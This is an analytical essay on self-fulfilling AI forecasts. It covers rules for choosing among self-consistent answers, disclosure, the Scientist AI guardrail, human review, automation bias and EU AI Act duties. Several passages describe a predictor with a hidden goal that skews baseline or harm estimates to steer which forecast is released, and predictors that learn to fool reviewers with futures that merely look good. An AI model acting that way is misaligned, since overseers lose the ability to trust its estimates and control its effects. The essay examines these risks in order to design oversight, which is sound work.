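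If all the founder's investors focused on the top of "10 to 90%", her chance would be 0.9, and if they all focused on the bottom, it would be 0.1. The range would still be correct, because a strongly self-consistent set contains the outcome of announcing any part of it, but whoever wrote the sentence around the range could decide which end people noticed. EFSA recommends giving a central estimate with the range to show which part is most likely, but notes that the estimate doesn't do this in the rare cases where the likely values form separate clusters. The founder's range resembles such a case, because its centre, 0.5, is not a self-consistent answer.

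### What a wide range is good for

Suppose the founder will leave her job only if her chance of success is above 30%. A forecast of "between 10 and 90%" doesn't settle whether she should leave. If she plans for the worst case, she stays, although her actual chance after this announcement is 41%.

A similar difficulty arises with conformal prediction, which gives a doctor, for example, a list of possible diagnoses that includes the right one in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the list does not show how credible each item is, so the best way to use it is undefined. Such lists suit people who want to make the worst outcome as good as possible, but not everyone has that aim. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) found that the lists are often long on ambiguous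 tasks such as choosing a tutoring strategy, which can make worst-case planning perform badly. Worst-case planning worked better on peer-review tasks, where the lists were shorter.

The founder's range is wide because several answers could become true, so further study of her business wouldn't narrow it. A doctor's list, by contrast, is long because the model can't identify the diagnosis. An oracle with a perfect model of the founder's investors could predict that announcing "10 to 90%" leads to a chance of 0.41. But if it announced 0.41 instead of the range, investors would react to that number and her chance would fall to 0.32.

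### Reactions to answers that nobody hears

The search requires predictions of what would follow from announcements the oracle never makes. With ends rounded to two decimal places, there are 5,151 possible ranges, and each founder's outcome provides evidence about only one of them. In Heitzig's design, a network estimates the probability of success after any hypothetical announcement, and separate code searches for the smallest set. Because the network always predicts a single probability, developers can train it with an ordinary scoring rule, as long as no training signal depends on which set the search selects. Heitzig leaves open how the network should learn about reactions to sets that are never announced.

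A fixed rule makes it harder to learn how predictions affect outcomes. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, explain that the features of each case usually determine a model's prediction completely, which can make it impossible to separate the prediction's effect from theirs. If similar founders always hear the same range, their results don't show how they would have done after hearing another. The paper identifies three situations in which the effects can be separated: when predictions vary at random, when the model in use has more parameters than its data require, and when predictions take only discrete values. Rounded ranges are discrete, so two nearly identical founders may fall on either side of a rounding boundary and hear different ranges, but comparing them shows only the effect of small changes. Random variation would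 give the oracle much more information, but it would mean breaking the rule for some founders.

Developers could fill in the gaps by assuming that similar cases react similarly to the same prediction. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier work that relies on this assumption and notes that the method also requires that no hidden factors affect both the prediction and the outcome.

These unobserved estimates could restore the power that the rule was meant to remove. Suppose every founder receives a forecast, so nobody observes the baseline, and the network estimates one founder's baseline at 0.81 when it is actually 0.4. The search then returns "81 to 90%". Her investors respond, which brings her chance to 0.83 and makes the range correct. Without the error, her chance would have been 0.22. A system with a goal could make the same error on purpose. Withholding the forecast from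 some founders at random would expose such errors.

### Someone still chooses the rule

Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between the smallest set and the even-handed one is a real decision, and leaves open which standard is better. For the founder, the choice determines whether the chance is 0.22 or 0.41.

The even-handed answer, which includes every equilibrium, is better for the founder, but the smallest interval is better for the bank. In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the self-consistent forecasts of a bank run were 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, with 0.6 as the dividing point between the other two. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.2 if the newspaper prints nothing, and depositors' reactions satisfy the two conditions of the interval theorem. The smallest interval is then 0.1 to 0.2, which should keep depositors calm. The even-handed answer has to include 0.9, and readers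 who focus on the top of that range may start the run.

Designers would at least choose the rule once, in public and before they knew who would ask, so they could not tailor the answer to a particular founder or bank. But if they knew what questions the oracle would mostly receive, they could still foresee which kinds of people the rule would favour.

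## What should be disclosed when several answers are self-consistent?

Whichever rule the designers choose, the founder cannot judge how it affects her unless someone tells her that the oracle had a choice. She cannot learn this from the oracle's accuracy record. If the oracle always announces 0.1, 10% of the founders who hear that number succeed, and if it always announces 0.9, 90% do, so its operators can truthfully report an equally good record in either case. Every self-consistent answer passes this check, and none produces the errors that, as King and Mertens (2023) point out, would normally prompt someone to investigate.

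Publishing the oracle's reasoning would help only a little more. If the oracle announces 0.9, its reasoning might be that investors will read the forecast, most will then stay, and well-funded startups in this market usually succeed. If it announces 0.1, its reasoning might be that investors will read the forecast, most will then leave, and underfunded startups usually fail. Each argument is true if the oracle announces the forecast it supports. A reader who sees only one of them has no reason to suspect that the other exists.

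Hardt and Mendler-Dünner propose judging predictive systems by their performativity as well as their accuracy. For a yes-or-no forecast, operators could publish the steepest slope of the reaction function. Readers who saw a slope above 1, like the founder's 1.33, would know that other self-consistent answers may exist, but not what they are or why the oracle announced this one.

### Explicit and audited criteria

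Bengio and colleagues address the choice in Requirement 5.19 of their 2026 paper. It covers every selection that the Scaffold makes outside the Predictor, including whether to release an answer at all and which of several self-consistent answers to release. Each selection must follow "explicit, audited criteria". They give these examples of acceptable ones:

- the training objective, which measures how far the Predictor is from the ideal posterior;
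- calibration on the training data;
- results on a fixed set of test questions;
- the fixed-point residual, which is the gap between a candidate answer and the Predictor's estimate of what would follow its release;
- predicted harm, for example preferring the answer that is less likely to lead to a specified harmful event.

The training objective, calibration and test results measure the Predictor as a whole. The founder's three answers come from the same Predictor, so these measures can't distinguish between them. Only the residual and the predicted harm can be used to compare the answers.

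Bengio and colleagues do not specify who should audit the criteria, and under their requirement no one has to tell the founder that other answers existed. They present the requirement as sufficient for their own analysis and do not settle what every acceptable Scaffold must do. An auditor could therefore approve a system whose users never learn that it chooses between possible futures for them.

### A specimen disclosure

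A fuller disclosure would tell the founder what the oracle could have announced instead. Suppose that investors would put in $0.3 million after hearing 0.1, $1.5 million after hearing nothing, $3 million after hearing 0.8 and $4 million after hearing 0.9, and that they lose all of it if she fails. (These amounts are invented.) The notice might then read:

- Released forecast: 0.9.
- Chance of success with no forecast: 0.4.
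- Other answers that would have come true if released alone: 0.1 and 0.8.
- Selection rule: release the answer with the lowest predicted chance that the startup fails.
- Who set the rule: the oracle's developer, which earns its income from investors.
- Search: all announcements from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with reactions estimated to within about 0.02.

A table would accompany it:

| Answer | Stability | Remaining inconsistency | Expected squared error | Chance that the startup fails | Chance that investors lose over $1 million |
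|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | stable | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.8 | unstable | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | stable | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The search entry matters because a coarse search can miss answers. If the Scaffold tested only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, it would detect only one place where the founder's curve crosses the diagonal, below 0.25. Its operators could then honestly report that 0.1 was the only answer they had found.

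The entry about who set the rule follows advice from the philosopher Carissa Véliz. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), she recommends asking whether forecasters have a conflict of interest, what evidence they have and who benefits if people believe them. Véliz is writing about technology executives who predict the future of AI, but the questions apply just as well to a company that sells forecasts to investors.

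### Three rules applied to the founder

Suppose the Scaffold must release the answer with the lowest remaining inconsistency. All three answers have an inconsistency of zero, so in theory the rule cannot select one. In practice, rounding would determine the result, because the system that Bengio and colleagues describe stores released numbers in binary, which cannot represent 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 exactly. With eight binary digits, the closest available numbers have inconsistencies of about 0.0008, 0.0001 and 0.0003, so the rule selects 0.8, the unstable answer. With nine digits, it selects 0.9.

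Accepting any answer within a small tolerance would be worse. The specimen's estimates are accurate to about 0.02, and with a tolerance of that size, any announcement from 0.72 to 0.95 would be accepted. The founder's chance would be 0.70 after the lowest of these announcements and 0.93 after the highest, and the tolerance gives no reason to prefer either. A disclosure therefore has to state the tolerance as well as the inconsistency of the released answer.

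Choosing the answer with the best expected score rules out 0.8 but leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied, since each has an expected squared error of 0.09. They also tie under the logarithmic score. A tiny estimation error would then decide between them. The rule would choose the lower answer if the Predictor put it at 0.099, but would choose 0.9 if the Predictor put the lower answer at 0.101. The rule is also less neutral than it looks, because it favours whichever outcome is easier to predict.

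Choosing the answer with the lowest predicted harm gives a clear result, but the result depends on how harm is defined. If harm means that the startup fails, the rule picks 0.9. The guardrail might block 0.1 anyway, because announcing it multiplies the odds of failure by six compared with announcing nothing. If harm means that investors lose more than $1 million, the rule picks 0.1, because investors who hear that number never invest that much.

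A vaguer definition would return part of the choice to the neural network, where nobody would see it by reading the Scaffold's code. Bengio and colleagues let designers describe the harmful event in ordinary language, and the Predictor spreads its probability over the possible meanings. Suppose the designers write "serious financial harm", which could mean either of the two events in the table. The rule then picks 0.9 if the Predictor's probability that they meant the startup's failure is above one in nine, and 0.1 if it is below.

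Bengio and colleagues call the definition of harm a very difficult normative question that people should settle. They add that the definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. That argument is less reassuring when the Scaffold also uses the definition to choose between answers, since a small change of wording can then change the founder's chance from 0.9 to 0.1.

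### Should a forecaster prefer the less harmful answer?

The argument for choosing by harm is that if two forecasts would be equally true and one would ruin people, it seems perverse to ignore the difference. In the newspaper example, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for a bank run are both self-consistent, and repeated correction leads to 0.9 from any starting point above 0.6 and to 0.1 from any below it. Suppose the risk is 0.65 if the newspaper prints nothing. A neutral rule that corrects the forecast from this baseline ends at 0.9, so the newspaper makes the run more likely when it could have printed 0.1 and been just as accurate.

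The argument against choosing a forecast this way is that the choice also expresses someone's values, and readers may take the forecast for pure evidence. Repeated many times, such choices can steer events. In Bengio and colleagues' random walk example, any probability from 1/4 to 3/4 that is forecast for a step to the right becomes the actual probability. Suppose the designers define harm as the marker ending up left of its starting point after 100 steps. A Scaffold that always chose the least harmful forecast would announce 3/4 at every step. The chance of harm would then be almost zero, compared with about 46% if it always announced 1/2.

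The result resembles what a Predictor would produce by secretly steering the marker, except that people wrote this aim down and can object to it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may act like an agent, provided that "any deployment-time agency is explicit and audited".

Heitzig worries that selection rules can be exploited, and this one could be exploited through the harm estimates. A Predictor with a hidden goal that favoured 0.1 could get it released just by exaggerating the harm of the other two answers, because the Scaffold would follow its rule. If the Scaffold never released 0.8 or 0.9, nobody would observe what happened after their release, so the exaggeration could go unnoticed.

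Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about epidemic models. *Performative Paternalism* (Ortmann, 2025) describes how published COVID-19 forecasts made people more cautious, which left many forecasts too high. Some philosophers argued that this influence could count in a model's favour, though only in hindsight. Winsberg and Harvard replied that influencing people is "never a legitimate purpose for a model". Lockdowns did harm as well as good, and in their view scientists should supply the estimates and let others weigh them. Donal Khosrowi proposed a test called orthogonality, under which modellers should make the same choices even if they change their minds about which outcomes are desirable.

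Heitzig's rules pass Khosrowi's test, but openly choosing among answers by the harm they would do fails it. Ortmann objects that putting accuracy and similar scientific virtues ahead of consequences is also a value judgement, and that scientists who expect their forecast to have an effect should not pretend otherwise. Ortmann does not object to steering when it is open and someone with authority has asked for it, as when a government hires economists to design an auction. Ortmann concludes that when forecasters cannot avoid steering, some choice must be justifiable.

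An oracle that has to print one number for the founder is in this position. It has a defence that the epidemic modellers lacked, because each of the founder's three answers would be true if printed. Winsberg and Harvard objected particularly to unlikely worst-case scenarios that modellers might publish to frighten people into acting. Disclosure removes the complaint that the forecaster is hiding a choice, but it does not give the forecaster authority to make that choice. A developer that earns its income from investors has no obvious right to decide whether to avoid harm to the founder or harm to the investors.

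Choosing the least harmful answer therefore seems easiest to defend in cases like the bank run, where almost everyone affected would prefer the same answer and a public body such as a central bank could approve the rule. In the founder's case, different answers favour different people, so a range chosen by a fixed rule, or no forecast at all, is easier to justify than a single number.

### Disclosure changes the reaction

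The founder's reaction function describes how investors respond to a single number, and they may respond differently to a notice that also lists two others. Suppose 2% of investors read the list as a range from 10% to 90%, and the rest look only at the released forecast of 90%. If all investors read it as a range, her chance would be 41%. With this mix, her chance is 89%, so the forecast is wrong by only one percentage point.

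The effect on the set of self-consistent answers is much larger. The answers 0.8 and 0.9 disappear and only about 0.11 remains, as happens when 2% of investors ignore the oracle. A Scaffold that required exact consistency would have to release 0.11 and drop the alternatives from the list. Investors would then see a bare number again, and the alternatives would return. So no list could accurately state which answers are correct *when the list is attached*. The specimen avoids this problem by listing answers that would have come true "if released alone". It should also give the remaining inconsistency of the notice as a whole, about 0.01 here.

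Investors may also discount a forecast once they know how the oracle chose it. If they learn that it always picks the answer in which startups succeed, some will treat a forecast of 0.9 as encouragement and ignore it, with the same result.

Ortmann gives an example in which explaining a risk increases it. An economist correctly states that a bank run will start if 10% of customers withdraw their money. The warning makes customers more nervous, so withdrawals by 5% are now enough to start a run. A notice that listed 0.9 as a possible forecast of a bank run could have the same effect, even if the newspaper's headline figure was 0.1.

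One way to limit this effect would be to give the complete record to an auditor immediately and publish it after the outcome is known. This delay makes more sense for bank runs than for the founder, who would learn about the alternatives too late to use them. There is little evidence on how people react to such notices. Regulators increasingly want organisations to show people their algorithmic scores, but *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2023) describes people's responses as understudied.

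### What an explanation trace can show

The Scientist AI can return its answer with an explanation trace that lists the statements the Explainer proposed and the Predictor weighed. A trace lets readers check the assumptions behind a number. If the founder knows that her main investor never consults oracles, she can see from the trace that the forecast relies on a false premise.

The Scaffold chose 0.9 over 0.1 after the Predictor had finished its work, so the trace does not show why. Operators could publish a trace for each self-consistent answer. The founder would then see that the arguments for 0.1 and 0.9 both assume investors follow the oracle, and differ mainly in the number investors hear. The Scaffold is ordinary code, so operators could also log exactly which answers it compared and which rule it applied.

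A trace of the Predictor's reasoning cannot be as complete as that log. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. It samples a few relevant statements from an enormous number, so a second run may produce a different explanation. A trace would also omit any knowledge that stays hidden inside the network.

### What researchers and the law ask for

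Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* that performative systems create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policymakers. They criticise algorithmic fairness researchers for concentrating on bias and discrimination while paying little attention to predictions that influence what happens, and they call on the field to investigate and manage such predictions.

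In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023) propose a more specific standard for tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They argue that such a tool may itself affect whether the person reoffends, so they ask for "explainability-in-context", which means explaining how a tool interacts causally with the people and institutions around it. Besides listing the features that raised a defendant's score, as an ordinary explanation does, developers and users would have to explain how the score affects the defendant. For the founder's oracle, that would mean publishing the reaction function, from which anyone could work out the three answers.

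European law does not go this far. Articles 13 and 15 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. Under Article 15, providers must state the accuracy metrics. If a system continues to learn after release, they must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs.

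Neither article, as adopted, mentions forecasts with several self-consistent values. A regulator could argue that deployers cannot properly interpret a forecast of 0.9 without knowing that 0.1 would also have come true, but a provider could reply that it had disclosed the system's high accuracy. The feedback rule fits even less well, because it concerns biased outputs and a self-consistent forecast matches the outcomes. It also covers only systems that keep learning, although a model that never changes can still make self-fulfilling forecasts. Under Article 13, information goes to deployers, not to the people whose prospects the system predicts. The founder's oracle would probably fall outside these rules anyway, because forecasting a company's success is not among the Act's high-risk uses.

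As of December 2026, neither article applies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and could use them to tell providers when to disclose alternative self-consistent answers.

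## What can human overseers do, and where do they become part of the problem?

Disclosure is useful only if somebody can act on it. Before the founder's oracle answers anything, people can define the harm it must avoid, set thresholds for acceptable risk, and choose or approve the rule that selects among self-consistent answers. They can then review a particular forecast before its release and measure its effects afterwards. The harm definitions, thresholds and selection rules apply to every founder, so people can debate them in public before any forecast exists. A reviewer, however, reads a particular forecast before judging it, and so becomes part of its audience.

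### The guardrail

In the Scientist AI, people define the harm and set the threshold, and the Scaffold applies both to each answer. The check that Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail works like this:

1. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary language and choose a threshold α.
2. The Scaffold obtains a candidate answer q.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the Scaffold releases q.
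4. The Predictor estimates the probability of H if the Scaffold releases nothing in reply to this question.
5. The Scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first. If the difference is α or more, it withholds the answer.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds (or logit) are the natural logarithm of that ratio. With c for the context in which someone asks, the quantity in step 5 is

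Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing))).

Suppose H is the failure of the founder's startup and α is ln 2, about 0.69, so that the Scaffold withholds any answer that at least doubles the odds of failure. Her reaction function gives these results:

| Candidate answer | Chance of failure | Odds of failure | Odds relative to silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
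| None | 0.60 | 1.5 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 9 | 6 times | withhold |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 2.25 | 1.5 times | release |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.11 | lower | release |

The announcement of 0.4 is false and costs her nine percentage points, but it passes. (The consistency condition would reject it, if the Scaffold applies that condition first.)

Whoever sets α should know that a log-odds threshold permits much smaller absolute increases in risk for rare harms than for common ones. With α at ln 2, the Scaffold withholds an answer that raises a risk from one in a million to two in a million, but releases one that raises a risk from 50% to 66%.

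A second threshold, A_safe, sets a limit on the extra risk from the whole period of use, but the check on each answer doesn't enforce it. Suppose α allows each answer to raise the odds of harm by up to 5%, and a hundred answers each raise them by 4%. The Scaffold releases all of them, and together they multiply the odds by about 50, which turns a risk of 0.1% into nearly 5%. People therefore have to set α with the expected number of questions in mind.

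### When silence is not safe

The guardrail measures harm against what would happen if the system gave no answer. Bengio and colleagues state that this assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option and that people take no action without one. They say the threshold needs a separate analysis where withholding an answer carries its own risk.

An epidemic warning shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a health ministry's system predicts a dangerous outbreak, and its designers defined H as panic buying that leaves patients without medicine. A public warning would raise the chance of H from 2% to 10%, which multiplies the odds by more than five, so the Scaffold withholds the warning. The warning would also have cut the chance of overwhelmed hospitals from 30% to 10%, but the calculation leaves out this benefit.

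A wider definition of harm would fix this case. If H covered overwhelmed hospitals as well as medicine shortages, releasing the warning would lower the overall risk of H, and the guardrail would let it through. But the designers would have to think of this before the outbreak. They could also prepare a fallback for withheld answers, such as sending the warning privately to the officials who run the hospitals.

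Silence can also alarm people. Suppose a newspaper prints the chance of a bank run every Friday, and depositors panic when the figure is missing, raising the chance of a run to 50%. A self-consistent forecast of 60% then passes the guardrail because it raises the odds only from 1 to 1.5, even if another self-consistent forecast would have kept the chance at 10%. The guardrail compares each candidate only with silence, so avoiding the 60% forecast depends on the selection rule.

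### Release, withhold or defer

A guardrail that compares one estimate with one threshold must either release or withhold, even when the estimate is little more than a guess. Heitzig briefly suggests estimating the harm as a credal set and adding the option to defer, but specifies only that the decision should depend on the upper end of the set.

The Scaffold could release an answer if the whole range of estimated risk is below the threshold, withhold it if the whole range is at or above the threshold, and pass it to a person if the range straddles the threshold. For the founder, the threshold is a 75% risk of failure, which represents a doubling of the odds. The Scaffold would then release an answer with an estimated risk of 55 to 70%, withhold one with 80 to 92%, and pass one with 65 to 85% to a person.

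Under this rule, reviewers get the cases in which the Predictor's estimate of a release's effects is least certain. Deferring to reviewers helps if they can find out more, for instance by phoning the founder's main investors. A reviewer who has only the forecast and its range has little to add, and may approve the system's proposal by default.

### The reviewer is also a reader

The reviewer is often the reader whose reaction to a forecast matters most. For example, the doctor who checks a prognosis may also decide whether treatment continues. If so, an accurate forecast has to account for what the reviewer will do after reading it.

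Approval can also change how strongly everyone else reacts to a prediction. If half of the founder's investors ignore the oracle, the only self-consistent answer is about 0.32. If official approval leads all of them to follow it, then 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all become self-consistent, and the reviewers face a choice that their involvement created.

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more serious problem. If reviewers reject whatever looks bad, they push a model that searches for predictable futures toward ones that look good, whether or not they are good. For example, a model that predicts what a security camera will show may forecast an image of a diamond sitting safely in a vault, but the camera would show the same image if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen in front of it.

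Reviewers' blind spots matter more if the system searches for a prediction that will pass review. Suppose a large question has 100 self-consistent futures, 20 of them bad, and reviewers recognise 15 of the bad ones. If the system picks a future at random, review cuts the chance of a bad one from 20% to about 6%. If the system picks the most predictable future that will pass, and that future is one of the five bad ones the reviewers miss, they will approve a bad future every time. The concern is therefore strong for a predictor rewarded for accuracy on outcomes it influences, and much weaker for one whose training gives it no incentive to favour any outcome.

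Developers could create such a search by accident if they trained on reviewers' decisions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. Bengio and colleagues object that this rewards answers for their effect on the people rating them. Developers would reward forecasts in the same way if they used a log of approved and rejected forecasts to choose the next version of the oracle.

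### How people respond to AI advice

Review also depends on people's willingness to disagree with a system or to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested the second in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants decline to answer. They chose questions on which their AI system's advice was almost always wrong.

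In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured accuracy and confidence. Without AI, participants answered 28% of the questions correctly and reported an average confidence of 29.6. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and their confidence rose to 75.9.

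Financial incentives helped a little. Participants with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2% when they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question. Those without AI declined 41% under the same incentives. The effect persisted when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, which is how most reviewers would see a forecast. Film trivia differs greatly from the work of a hospital or a central bank, and professional reviewers may be more careful. But the results are a reason to have reviewers record their own estimate before they see the system's.

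People sometimes override AI advice, but often when it is correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so they would have done better by always following it. These figures alone don't prove that people can't tell good advice from bad, because when most advice is correct, even random overrides will mostly reject correct advice. Stronger evidence is that richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the advice without helping them tell when it was correct.

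*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) studies a case closer to self-fulfilling prediction. Its 1,305 participants were given versions of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. In the main version, Box A holds one dollar, and the participant can take both boxes or only Box B. Box B holds three dollars if an AI has predicted that the participant will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that they will take both. The contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking only Box B.

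In the second experiment, 42 to 45% of participants who wrongly believed that an AI had predicted their choice left the dollar behind, compared with 15% when a random process had filled the box. In a third experiment with everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, 10.6% of choices followed this pattern with no prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's. An AI's forecast may therefore gain influence when a human expert approves it.

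In the fourth experiment, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the others it always predicted both. Although these predictions never changed, their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It probably happened because people who kept finding Box B empty learned to take both boxes, which made the prediction of "both" come true more often. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy hardly changed, but an overseer who saw only the accuracy figures could still conclude that the system was improving.

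### What European law expects of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on a system's output.

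Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act's rule on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of this bias, although it arises in the organisation that uses the system, and psychological research traces it partly to motivation and working conditions there. Deployers must assign competent people to oversight but have no matching duty about bias. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

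Self-fulfilling forecasts make human oversight harder. If a bank refuses a firm credit because of a forecast of default and the firm then fails, the failure seems to show that the overseer was right to rely on the forecast. Following such a forecast may even be reasonable rather than biased. A shareholder who expects others to sell has good reason to sell too, and knowing about automation bias doesn't change that. The duty to detect anomalies also helps little, because a self-consistent forecast produces none.

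Only for remote biometric identification does the Act require two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Two people can check a face against a photograph because the face stays the same whatever the system reports. The same check would not settle the founder's forecast, since two reviewers could both confirm 0.9 and two others could equally well confirm 0.1.

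Like the other high-risk rules, Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The 2026 amendments did not change its wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* page marks every passage that the amendments changed, and it marks none in this article. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. There is still time for that, because most of the standards for high-risk systems are unfinished. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only the one on quality management and were still developing the rest.

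### Measuring what a forecast does

Withholding the oracle's forecast from randomly chosen founders would reveal its influence, and a more detailed trial could also show how that influence works. The essay *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* recommends separating, where ethical, the steps of making a prediction, showing it to someone, and acting on it. The essay is about AI systems that infer people's mental states, but the design also suits the founder's oracle.

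Suppose the oracle forecasts 0.1 for each of 900 founders in her position, and its operators divide them at random into three equal groups. They store the forecast unseen for one group, show it only to the founder in another, and show it to both founder and investors in the last. The result for founders who hear the forecast alone is an invented figure that allows for some discouragement:

| Who sees the forecast of 0.1 | Successes out of 300 | Success rate | Average squared error |
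|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Founder only | 105 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Founder and investors | 30 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In normal use investors see every forecast, so an ordinary audit would look only at the bottom row, where the forecast is perfectly calibrated and has the lowest error in the table. The top row shows that 90 more startups out of 300 would have succeeded if nobody had seen the forecast. Chance would rarely shift this 30-point difference by more than about seven percentage points either way. The middle row suggests that most of the damage comes from how investors respond to the forecast, so keeping forecasts private would prevent most of it.

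The people who judge the results must not have seen the forecast either. The same essay points out that a clinician's assessment is not independent evidence if the clinician has already read the model's classification. It also suggests letting some people delay or reject a prediction, then checking whether their behaviour moves towards it less than other people's.

Founders in the three groups may compete for the same money. If investors who read a forecast of 0.1 put their money into startups with no forecast instead, the withheld group will do better than it would in a world without the oracle, and the comparison will exaggerate the harm. Operators can reduce this problem by randomising whole cities or hospitals instead of individuals, but they then need many more people to get a precise result.

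They can also release the oracle in stages, with the order chosen by lot, and compare places that have it with places that are still waiting. Early results can be falsely reassuring, however. This is what happens to the founder if the oracle always announces the self-consistent answer that repeated correction reaches from the baseline, and investors who don't follow it behave as if it had said nothing:

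| Share of investors who follow the oracle | Her chance of success | Drop from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The first quarter of the investors lowers her chances by three percentage points, and the last quarter lowers them by thirteen. The early effect is much harder to detect. A trial needs over 4,000 founders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 30 to detect a thirty-point drop. Operators who stopped measuring after a small pilot would probably have found no effect.

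### Where trials stop working

Randomly withholding a forecast is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether the forecast helps. No ethics committee should approve a trial of an epidemic warning if withholding the warning is likely to cause deaths in the towns that don't receive it. In the founder's trial, the risk falls instead on the founders whose investors hear the forecast. The organisers would need a rule for stopping early, and would have to tell participants beforehand that a forecast might damage their prospects.

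A withheld group also shows only what happens when no prediction is announced. Testing whether a prediction of 0.9 would come true would require announcing it to randomly chosen founders. The announcement would be honest if the estimate of the reaction function was right. If the estimate was wrong, the experiment might lead founders to give up their jobs and investors to lose millions.

Some events, such as a war or a national banking crisis, have no control group. Overseers can still vary who hears a forecast and when, or study similar past events, but they will have to rely more on models of how people react and less on measurement.

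### Contest the forecast or fix the rule?

Some practitioners doubt that overseers should be looking for self-consistent answers at all. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of building predictive systems for governments. They start from cases such as a prosecutor's office that ranks its files by a score. The score affects which witnesses staff interview and which evidence they analyse, and therefore which cases become strong. De Unánue and Sobrino regard this as normal in applied machine learning, and think the right response is "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking".

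De Unánue and Sobrino propose judging a model by its effects, compared with what the organisation did before. They cite a system for reducing pretrial detention, which its developers compared with the rule that court services already used. The people responsible for a policy, not the technicians, should choose its objectives and revisit them as the model changes the world around it. De Unánue and Sobrino reject one-time certification because an audit before release covers only one moment in a system's life. They want institutions to have a permanent channel for reporting that a system no longer serves its purpose, and the power to change its objectives.

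This view fits the founder's case in one respect, because someone needs to notice that forecasts of 0.1 are ruining startups, and calculating fixed points won't reveal this if the designers misjudged the investors. But people usually contest forecasts that turn out wrong, and the forecasts for her startup turn out right. De Unánue and Sobrino also hold that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would happen without it. Randomly withholding forecasts does allow this, at least roughly, and an institution that never withheld any would have little evidence for contesting a forecast that kept coming true.

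Heitzig worries that a system could learn to exploit the choice between answers, which is another reason to set the rule for choosing in advance. An institution that keeps reconsidering which forecast to release makes that choice repeatedly. The risk is greatest if officials consult the same oracle about whether to change its rule. Investors and other interested parties could also lobby for the answer they prefer. A fixed rule gives both the system and these parties fewer chances to influence which forecast is released.

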